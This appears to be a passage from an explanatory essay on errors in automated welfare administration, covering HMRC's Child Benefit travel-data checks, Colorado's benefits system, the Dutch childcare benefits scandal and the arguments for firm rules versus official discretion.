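A class action took longer, with the state agreeing to pay 20 million dollars in 2022 and a court giving final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people share the money, according to Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers. The agency's reviews had covered cases against 49,910 people. One reason for the gap is a 2019 state Supreme Court decision that reduced the number who could claim, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment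 Fraud* (2022). One of the claimants' lawyers told Bridge Michigan that everyone who qualified would receive more than they had lost.

### Asking which weeks a person worked

A reviewer checking the Australian woman's alleged debt of 5,200 dollars should start with her payslips. There are 13, dated from July to December. The reviewer then asks the woman which weeks she worked and asks the employer when her job ended. Their answers match the payslips, and all 13 fortnights on benefit came later, so the reviewer cancels the debt. Recalculating the annual total could not have shown that she worked and received benefit at different times, because the total contains no dates.

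Asking the same questions about the man who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight turns up 26 payslips and a real debt. Because the questions separate people who owe something from those who don't, an agency has good reason to ask them even if it mainly wants its money back.

A reviewer can learn when a person earned their money by asking, "Which weeks did you work, and what were you paid for each?" A person can truthfully answer yes to "Did you earn 26,000 dollars last year?" without showing when they earned it, as happened with people who confirmed their annual pay under Robodebt. Software can help if the record stores a start date and an end date with every amount. It can then automatically compare amounts that cover the same period, and send a case to a reviewer when the periods differ.

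Sometimes nobody can produce the payslips. Michigan's agency often struggled to get a weekly breakdown of wages from employers, and during its review it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied that breakdown. Some people who had worked while claiming will have benefited from this. Under Robodebt, the department had put the burden of proof on recipients, and charged those who could not find their old payslips as if the average were correct.

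## Empty fields and missing records

A payslip that nobody can find leaves a gap in the record, and someone has to decide what the gap means. Suppose Marta's council adds a field for a partner's monthly income and she leaves it empty. The blank could mean any of these things:

| What the blank means | Marta's situation | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | She has no partner | Stop asking |
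| None | Her partner earned nothing | Record £0 |
| Unknown | His pay varies and she doesn't know this month's figure | Accept a later answer, or ask him |
| Refused | She would rather not say | Tell her why the figure matters and what happens without it |
| Never collected | She applied on an old form that had no such question | Ask her now |

Many databases store all five as the same empty cell. A rule that adds up household income needs a number, so the cell is often treated as zero. Zero is right if the partner earned nothing, and harmless if there is no partner. If Marta doesn't know what her partner earns, a zero raises her benefit this month and leaves her in debt once his actual income is recorded.

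A second field that records why the first is empty would solve most of this. Staff also have to keep a list of what each reason code means, or they may be left with codes they can't explain, as Rotterdam was with language code 0. Making the income field compulsory would remove the blanks, but people in all five situations would still apply, and some might enter false information, as officials had advised Amir to do.

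### An empty address field

Four people might apply for a council hardship payment and all end up with no address in their records. The council wants the address because it pays only people who live in its area and sends its decisions by post. Dan has lost his flat and sleeps on friends' sofas. Carol has just moved into a new building that is missing from the website's drop-down list of addresses. Tom overlooked the question. Ewa typed her address correctly, but the overnight transfer from the website to the payments system dropped it.

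If the website won't submit a form without an address, Tom sees his mistake and fixes it in seconds. A required field works well where most blanks are like Tom's. Dan and Carol can't submit the form with the address left blank. Carol may pick the building next door and Dan may enter the flat he has lost, which gives the council two false records that look complete. Or they may give up, and then the council has no application from either of them to count. Ewa gets through the website, but the payments system then rejects her for leaving out something she supplied.

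People without a street address met this problem at polling stations in North Dakota. State law required voters to show identification with a residential street address, but many Native Americans on the state's reservations had none and collected their post from a post office box, which did not count. Poll workers turned some of them away in 2014, and in October 2018 the US Supreme Court let a later version of the requirement apply to that autumn's election. Tribal governments hurriedly assigned addresses and printed new identification cards. In 2020 the state settled lawsuits over the requirement, agreeing among other things that these voters could mark their homes on a map. A map was enough because election officials needed the address mainly to establish where the voter lived.

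Some systems fill the blank with a default so that the case can move on. The council's software might enter the address of the town hall. All four applicants would then pass the test for living in the area, as would someone a hundred miles away who also left the address blank. Their decision letters would all go to the town hall. A program that looks for several claims from one address, which can be a sign of fraud, would flag these claims.

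Software can reliably fill in Ewa's address by copying it from the website's own record. For the others, it might use the last address the council has on record. Even if nine in ten residents still live where they did a year ago, this estimate will be right much less often for people whose address is blank, because those who have just moved or lost a home are more likely to leave it blank. Statisticians describe such values as not missing at random. Robodebt also relied on estimates, using averages in place of missing fortnightly earnings.

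A statistical system may instead count the blank as a warning sign. Suppose 2% of past applications with an address were fraudulent, and 6% of those without one. A program that learns from these cases will correctly find that a missing address triples the risk. But 94 of every 100 applicants who gave no address are honest, and Dan will be given extra risk points for as long as he has nowhere to live. The pattern might justify phoning him, but not refusing his application.

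Asking takes more time than the other treatments, but it lets the council tell the four applicants apart. The council should check its own systems first. If 300 applications lost their addresses on the same night, the transfer failed, and staff can repair it without contacting Ewa. For the rest, a useful question offers the likely reasons as options, including "I have no fixed address" and "my address is not on the list". Dan can then name the area where he sleeps and give a friend's address for his post, which meets both of the council's needs. The council has to ask by phone, text or email because it has no address to write to. It also needs to decide in advance what to do if an applicant doesn't answer, because it still won't know why the address is missing.

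### The missing journey home

When a whole record is missing, such as a flight that never reached the database, software may not even have an empty field to detect. The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had this problem when it used travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming Child Benefit. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

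HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. With some exceptions, the claimant has to live in the UK. HMRC checks this when someone first claims, but may then hear nothing from the family until the child turns 16. It relies on parents to report a move abroad, and some don't. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25 through fraud and error of all kinds, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit.

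HMRC used travel data to look for the families who had left. Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, before a flight. The Home Office compared these with a list of claimants and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks, usually because there was a record of a flight out but none of a flight back.

People living in Britain can have a record of a flight out and none of a flight back for many reasons. The airline data recorded an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancelled at the last minute looked the same as one who had left. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, from the investigative news site The Detail, describes a woman who didn't board because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care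 with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the comparison missed at first because it used only flights. People in Northern Ireland flew from a local airport and returned through Ireland, across a land border where crossings weren't recorded. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to somebody else.

Better border records would have helped, but they were not available. The UK does not currently collect border-control data when people leave, and its arrivals data are not on the systems that the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

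### The 2024 pilot

HMRC followed that advice in its pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 of these for simple reasons, such as a claimant who had died or was already under another enquiry. Experienced compliance officers then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone had kept working for a British employer during or after the supposed absence, the officers dropped the case and the family heard nothing. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches.

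The check took judgement, because a person can appear in the payroll system without living in Britain. Occupational pensions are recorded there too, and a pensioner can draw one in Spain. A company director can be on a British payroll while living abroad, and an international employer may pay somebody who works overseas. A British wage was good evidence that a person had stayed, but the lack of one proved little, because self-employed people are not in PAYE.

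HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 cases, immediately suspending each family's payments and asking for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of the families ineligible. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time, so the travel data performed well by comparison. HMRC took the result as support for suspending payments immediately. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, even with experienced staff and the payroll check.

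The pilot's results also show how a fairly accurate source can produce so many mistakes. HMRC found 2,245 people in the sample ineligible, leaving nearly 198,000 others. If almost all of those lived in the UK, the travel data wrongly picked out about 1,900 of them, or 1%. Those 1,900 made up almost half of the matches because the sample had far more residents than emigrants. An official who knew only that the data were right about 99% of residents might easily trust a match far too much.

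Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* gave early figures for the pilot, reporting that 15 investigators had removed 2,600 people and stopped £17 million in wrong payments. The National Audit Office gives lower figures of £15 million and 2,245 people. The number of people is 14% lower, which fits the report in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

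### The first rollout

HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, after a workshop in May where operational staff, analysts and policy staff agreed two changes. The first change moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. The second lengthened the form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The new form had 73 questions over 14 pages, and HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received it.

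The third change, which nobody planned, was that the rollout covered absences from the previous five years, while the pilot had covered 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. As a result of the longer period, parents received letters about holidays from years earlier, and HMRC sometimes questioned a claim because of a trip taken before the child was born.

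By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every one. Families had a month to prove that they lived in the UK. For destinations outside Europe, HMRC asked for bank statements, a letter from the child's school, medical records, and tickets showing when they had left and come back, which a mother who had never boarded the plane could not produce.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not a computer, had opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand, following guidance. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, also stressed in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC makes no automated decisions to end entitlement, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). On a strict definition, then, the suspensions were human decisions. But the payroll record was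 the main context that could have stopped a mistaken suspension, and HMRC had told staff not to look at it until the end. They had little information except the match, much as Michigan's investigators had the same averaged wages as the computer.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. Of the 826 claimants there who received an enquiry, HMRC eventually confirmed 744, or 90%, as eligible. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a senior HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is only partly convincing. If nine in ten of those 140 people had been eligible, anyone who counted them separately would have noticed. But the payroll check may have already removed many of them, which would have hidden the fault until HMRC moved the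 check.

Claimants' phone calls were the first clear sign of trouble. HMRC handled 132 calls about the checks in the week beginning 15 September and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. The total number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, but still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

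HMRC then trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check and applied it to the open cases. By mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 families. HMRC could therefore have used a basic check, which new staff could learn in a few weeks, instead of the full check or none. Doing it first would have spared those families a suspension. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, gave them four more weeks to reply, and apologised.

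### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. Its figures are from April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
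| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Both the 54% and the 38% include the people whom the payroll check removed, so moving the check doesn't explain the fall between them. The move did greatly affect who lost money. Without the 5,327 people the check eventually removed, the rollout would have suspended 18,467 families, and 49% of them would have been ineligible instead of 38%. The equivalent figure in the pilot was 61%. By this rough calculation, moving the check explains about half of the gap between the pilot and the rollout in how often a suspension was right.

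Several other differences could explain the rest. HMRC attributes the lower rate mainly to the phone calls, and the National Audit Office agrees that accepting a person's word probably made it easier to pass. HMRC also says the simpler payroll check was less robust than the original and tended to favour the claimant. Both changes would raise the number of people counted as eligible, some of whom may not have been. The five-year search probably caught more people who had come home long ago, and they really were eligible. The 73-question form could have had the opposite effect if it discouraged eligible people from replying. Nobody has separated these effects, so comparing the two stages cannot show how accurate the travel data were on their own, or how much the staff's experience helped.

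HMRC also counts people who never replied as "ineligible". In both stages, it ended payments to anyone who did not respond. According to Dunton, the cases still open when Marks reported to MPs in January 2026 were those of claimants who had not answered letters or calls, and HMRC presumed that they had left the country. HMRC's revised monthly figures show about 1,000 findings of ineligibility by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February. If Marks's description also holds for the revised figures, HMRC made most of these findings because the claimant had not replied.

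A claimant's failure to reply is better evidence of emigration than a missing flight record. A parent still living in Leeds has a strong reason to phone when their Child Benefit stops, while one who emigrated two years ago may never open the letter. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people affected by the rollout. But some claimants still in the UK may not reply either, because letters go astray and some people cannot face answering 73 questions. By the end of April, about 300 claimants had completed a mandatory reconsideration, the internal review that a person requests before going to a tribunal, and may have won back their entitlement.

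 HMRC's count of ineligible families fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as these reviews went on and people sent more evidence.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts of eligible claimants who lost their payments range from about 8,000 to 17,000. The lowest, "over 8,000", comes from the National Audit Office's announcement of its findings. It matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry, but leaves out the 5,327 whom the later payroll check cleared, although they had lost their payments too. Adding them gives 14,156, or 59% of everyone in the rollout, which is the better figure for April 2026.

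The highest count is the 17,048 that Marks gave MPs in January, or 71% of the cases. That figure was wrong because HMRC had included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In March, HMRC replaced it with 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible, with about 500 cases still open.

Marks (2026) gave the latest figures in a letter to the Treasury Committee dated 2 September 2026. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, and about 100 cases remained open. The number of eligible families had grown since March because HMRC had closed most of the open cases and reversed some of its earlier findings.

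For April, HMRC counted 9,500 families as ineligible, while the National Audit Office counted 9,010. Most of the difference comes from 507 people who had asked HMRC to reconsider after it found them ineligible. The National Audit Office counted them as undecided, but HMRC appears to have kept counting them as ineligible until it reversed its decision.

The early percentages also made the scheme look far worse than it was. Eligible people tended to phone quickly, while HMRC could close the other cases only after those people had failed to reply. HMRC had found the person ineligible in only 8% of closed cases by the end of December, but in 41% by the end of February.

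### Savings and harm

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected to save £128 million that year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims, but it found fewer than half that many. Based on the pilot, it had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3 for every £1 from work of this kind, so the scheme could fall well short of its target and still pay for itself.

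The harm is harder to measure in money. A family with two children loses £44.95 for each week of suspension at 2026–27 rates, and HMRC later paid back what it had withheld. Some families told journalists about the stress of losing the money without warning and having to hand over medical records and bank statements. HMRC cannot say how long families waited on average. It had finished with 76% of eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 families still waiting for a decision in the new year.

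By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. It cites this low total and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. Neither is strong evidence, because compensation went to people who came forward and could show a loss or distress.

### The March 2026 redesign

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 in a different order. Staff look at payroll records first, and HMRC then writes to the remaining families while continuing to pay them. It suspends payments only if a family does not reply within a month, and allows another month before it ends the claim.

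In an internal report obtained by The Detail, HMRC had defended immediate suspension as a way to protect public money and prompt people to get in touch. Suppose that 40 of 100 families are ineligible, the same share as in the first rollout, and that each family has two children and receives about £195 a month. If HMRC waits a month before suspending payments, it pays £7,800 to the ineligible families, some of which it can recover. If it suspends payments at once, it withholds £11,700 from the eligible families. Recovering money from someone who has moved abroad may be difficult, but one month's payments are small compared with several years of wrong payments.

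HMRC also filled some of the gaps in the travel data. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. The new form has 15 questions and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It also has an option, requested by advice groups, for people who did not travel as planned. The woman whose child had the seizure can use it to explain why there was no journey home, though she still has to send evidence that she lives in the UK.

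The payroll check will miss some eligible families. In the first rollout, it did not clear 62% of the families who turned out to be eligible. The Detail reports that most cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits, and the check does not cover them. For these families, the month's notice matters more than the check.

HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, had a separate team check how every case was handled, and phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases found the claimant ineligible, and takes this as a sign that the checks still work. That is plausible, since the first rollout's figure would have been similar, at 49%, if it had excluded the people cleared by the payroll check. But five-sixths of the cases were still open, and the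 first rollout's percentage changed a great deal as its cases closed.

Marks now expects the savings to fall below the £350 million the government announced. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period for absences, with a safeguard against opening enquiries where the absence came before the Child Benefit award. The safeguard would prevent enquiries into absences from before a child was born, but it would not help a parent who cancelled a flight four years ago and has since deleted the email proving the cancellation.

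## Rules and scores that leave no room for exceptions

HMRC stopped payments because its records had gaps. A decision can also be wrong when every field is correct, if the rule does not fit the case.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) treats a mismatch between a rule and its purpose as normal, because every rule generalises. A restaurant that puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign wants its customers to eat in peace. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers some cases its purpose does not, such as a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it misses some cases its purpose covers, such as a customer with a pig. Neither mismatch makes it a bad rule. In a review of Schauer's longer book on the subject, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew explains that an awkward case raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

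A waiter who treats a "no dogs" sign as a rule of thumb asks what it is for and lets a guide dog in. If he refuses simply because the sign forbids dogs, the rule is what Schauer calls entrenched. A sensible waiter might take a position in between, admitting the guide dog but refusing a friendly spaniel because he sees some value in having a rule. A program with only a yes-or-no field for dogs can't make that distinction, so it turns both dogs away.

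Schauer adds that admitting the guide dog seems to require less authority than excluding the pig, because excluding the pig extends the rule to an animal it does not mention. Similarly, someone reviewing adverse decisions can often justify waiving a condition that serves no purpose in a particular case, but needs a much stronger reason to refuse a person who meets every written condition.

### Turning a policy into code

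Policymakers can write "reasonable" and leave the waiter, or the caseworker, to work out what it means. A programmer needs a number. Suppose Marta's council automates its help with rent:

| The council's policy | The programmer's version | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a reasonable rent | Rent of £750 or less | A wheelchair user pays £790 for the only ground-floor flat available |
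| Ignore short absences from home | Absence of less than 28 days | A tenant spends five weeks in hospital |
| No help for students, unless they care for a child | Student: refuse | A student has a baby |

The £750 might be the average local rent, or it might come from an old spreadsheet. Either way, choosing it decided a policy question that the council had left open, and the programmer may not have noticed. The last row is worse because the policymakers did answer the question, and their answer was lost.

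In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron describes a US law that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, which help people on low incomes buy food. The limit had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer might well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Citron also cites a lawyer's account of information technology specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. In that situation, the code can match the policy perfectly because the policymakers have already given up the exceptions.

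#### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System in September 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A private company built the software, and state programmers wrote the rules it applied. According to Citron, the programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules by April 2007.

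One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third, which affected food stamps, did not count phone bills as a household expense. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

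Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in the hundreds of thousands. She also cites a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, which is consistent with her figure because it would add up to at most about 340,000 over the period. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled. That percentage is less useful for judging the code because it covers errors of any kind, including those that staff may have made.

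Staff could see that some results were wrong but had no proper way to correct them, so they entered fictitious data to get the right result. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the programmers fixed the rule in March 2007. Applicants were in a weaker position than the staff because the system kept no record of which rules it had applied. A woman who lost her Medicaid could not find out whether the state had made a mistake about her income or about the law.

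In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for food stamp errors, according to a Georgetown University case study (GCPI, 2026). The Colorado Benefits Management System is still in use. The state has paid the contractor Deloitte between $30 million and $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update it, according to calculations in the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025).

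*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later study of similar failures, attributes the wrong rules mostly to mistakes and inattention. Citron's remedy is to have independent policy experts invent cases with known answers, and to run them through the system before launch and after every policy change. One case about a student with a baby would have exposed the error in the last row of the table. Such tests become more important if nobody writes the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claims its artificial intelligence (AI) system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. An expert then has no written rule to compare with the statute and can only check what the system does with particular cases.

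### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the account after the year ends. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the bill lost the whole benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,800 and the mother pays €1,200. She has receipts for €11,500 and can't account for the last €500. If the authority reduced her benefit in proportion, she would be entitled to €10,350 and would have to repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would be entitled to nothing and would have to repay the full €10,800, which she has already spent on childcare.

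In practice, a debt could cover several years. A review on Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship, describes demands for tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over minor administrative errors. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced, went bankrupt or lost their parental rights. More than half of the wrongly accused families had immigrant backgrounds.

#### Who made the rule so harsh

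The statute was part of the problem. It required parents to repay whatever the tax authority had overpaid, and until 2020 it contained no general clause for cases of hardship. But the rule that a parent with €500 missing was entitled to nothing came from the tax authority's interpretation of the statute, not from its text.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. On 23 October 2019, it ruled instead that the benefit should be based on the costs a parent had actually paid, and that the authority could consider a family's circumstances before reclaiming money. The court reached this result by reinterpreting the existing law, which had therefore never required the harshest outcome.

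Besides applying a harsh rule, officials treated parents with suspicion. Ranchordas (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State*, describes how the authority cancelled the benefits of 300 families in 2014 and demanded repayment for earlier years. She blames performance targets, human bias and incompetence, and reports a whistleblower's allegation that some of the evidence was falsified. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five signs that assessors now look for in old files: stopping a benefit without assessing the individual case, demanding too many documents, conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for a missing document, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. The authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or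 gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

Later findings qualify Ranchordas's statement that, as far as the public knew, algorithms were not to blame. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

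Even so, the model affected which parents officials checked, not how much they owed. An investigation of their childcare agency, not a score, brought the 300 families to officials' attention. Other parents would have received the same ruinous demands if the authority had scrapped the model but kept the all-or-nothing rule. With the model in place but benefits reduced in proportion, the authority would still have singled out foreign nationals, but a missing €500 would have cost the mother €450.

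In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

#### Compensation so far

The state pays every recognised victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 of the roughly 70,000 parents in the scheme, according to the government's written answers to MPs in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60% of the victims who went through the full assessment received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in compensation of this kind.

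A quick first check missed 14,805 of the recognised parents, about a third, and the state accepted them only after the full assessment. Courts ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed that date in 14,083 cases.

Some of the recognised parents may not have been victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources had worked closely on the assessments. They estimated that at least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised. The disputed cases include parents whose benefit the authority had stopped because they had not replied to its letters. Assessors could accept these parents as victims if the authority could not prove that it had written to them.

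Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the recovery, calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. That is a fair objection to counting victims from those records alone, but it does not show that 20,000 is too high. Palmen considers repeating the assessments the only way to find out but has ruled it out, and the parents will keep the money.

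Many parents are also claiming for further losses, such as damage to their health or income. By June 2026 the state had received more than 20,000 of these claims. It expected about 26,000 and hoped to settle them all by the end of 2027. In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the state would probably miss that target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

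### How a score is rigid

A score can combine many facts, so it seems more flexible than a rule. A parent with one missing receipt and nine years of correct claims might receive a low risk score, whereas a simple rule would depend only on the receipt. But if the model has no input for house fires, a parent who lost the receipt in one gets the same score as any other parent with an identical record.

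Adding the input may not help much if the situation is rare. Suppose an authority trains a model on 100,000 past claims, of which 40 come from parents whose childminder died during the year, leaving nobody to supply the last receipts. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors across all the claims, and wrongly flagging all 40 lowers its accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Training would not make a change that corrected those 40 but caused 50 new errors elsewhere, because the total number of errors would rise.

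Programmers can strengthen this effect without meaning to. They often prevent a decision tree from separating groups below a certain size, which is sensible because a pattern in a handful of cases is often a coincidence. But with a minimum of 50 claims, the tree can't give the 40 parents a branch of their own, even if the record states that the childminder died. The model therefore learns least from the people whose circumstances most need an exception.

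Anyone who can read Colorado's rules can find the missing exception. A model trained on past claims might ignore the death of a childminder without any written rule to show it, so its designers may discover the problem only when somebody tests such a case or a parent complains.

### The case for firm rules

The Dutch scandal makes it tempting to give every official the power to make exceptions. There are strong reasons not to.

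People can plan around a firm rule. If Marta knows that the council helps with rents up to £750, she can check whether her rent qualifies before she signs a lease. If an official decides whether the rent is reasonable, she has to sign without knowing whether she will get help. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow points out that a detailed rule takes more effort to write than a vague standard, but the legislator only has to write it once. With a standard, citizens and officials have to work out what it means in each case. Rules are therefore more efficient where similar cases come up often, as they do in tax and benefits.

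Firm rules also protect people from the arbitrary judgment of officials. The Dutch student-grants officials who gave a girl less because she could sew were using their discretion. Even well-meaning people judge the same case differently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test at an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected around 10%. In a study of American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, so the outcome could depend more on the judge than on anything the applicant said.

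Schauer's own defence of rules is about who should hold power. A rule-maker who distrusts the judgement of those applying the rule may accept some bad results to prevent worse ones. Suppose a rule gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong. Officials who may depart from it correct 30 of those but wrongly depart from it in 60 others, which leaves 80 wrong decisions. They would make fewer mistakes by following the rule, even though each of them could point to people treated badly under it. Promising to depart only when the rule is clearly wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the 60 mistaken departures also seemed clearly right at the time. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* goes further, arguing that rules work best when people treat them as binding in every case they cover, even though they are not strictly binding in all of them.

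Critics of automation accept much of this. Citron prefers well-built automation where consistency matters more than discretion, but she would not automate laws under which an official "may" act or people can plead extenuating circumstances. Ranchordás wants more empathy in government but does not ask for regular exceptions or individualised justice.

### Binns and the claim of the individual

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits rather than simply generalising from other cases. Like Alkhatib and Bernstein, he contrasts an algorithm's fixed criteria with a person's ability to recognise that an unforeseen fact matters. He concludes that individual justice depends on human judgement, but accepts that this kind of justice can conflict with consistency and other kinds of fairness.

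People generalise too. An official who believes a mother's story about a fire draws on other stories she has heard, but the official can also ask a question that isn't on the form. Judging whether officials use that ability well requires evidence about how they depart from scores and rules.

The defence of firm rules seems weak at first in the Dutch case. Parents could hardly plan around the all-or-nothing approach, since few would have guessed that a missing €500 could cost them €10,800. The approach also treated different cases alike, because the mother with €500 missing owed as much as someone who had claimed €10,800 for childcare that never took place.

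Nor did consistency help. *Noise* divides error into bias, the average mistake, and noise, the scatter around that average:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose ten officials each decide the mother's debt, which should be €450. Their answers average €1,450, a bias of €1,000, with a typical scatter of €2,000. Their mean squared error is 1,000² + 2,000², or 5 million. The all-or-nothing rule produces €10,800 every time, so it has no noise, but its bias of €10,350 gives a mean squared error of about 107 million. The officials do far less harm than the rule, even though they disagree widely.

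But preventing most of the damage did not require individual judgement. The proportional approach that the court adopted in 2019 is also a rule, and a program can calculate the €450 without any information about the mother. In Kaplow's analysis, a rule can be as detailed as its drafters are willing to make it. The officials' conduct also supports the case for rules. They had discretion when they stopped benefits and labelled parents, and they used it against the parents. Requiring officials to ask for a missing document before stopping a payment would have protected more families than a general invitation to use discretion.

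Binns's argument applies to the remaining cases, where even a better formula could not be used to establish whether a childcare agency had deceived a mother, whether she had paid the €500 in cash, or whether reclaiming even a correct debt would put her out of her home. A person had to ask, and the law had to allow the answer to change the decision. Before October 2019, a judge who asked would usually have had to uphold the debt anyway.

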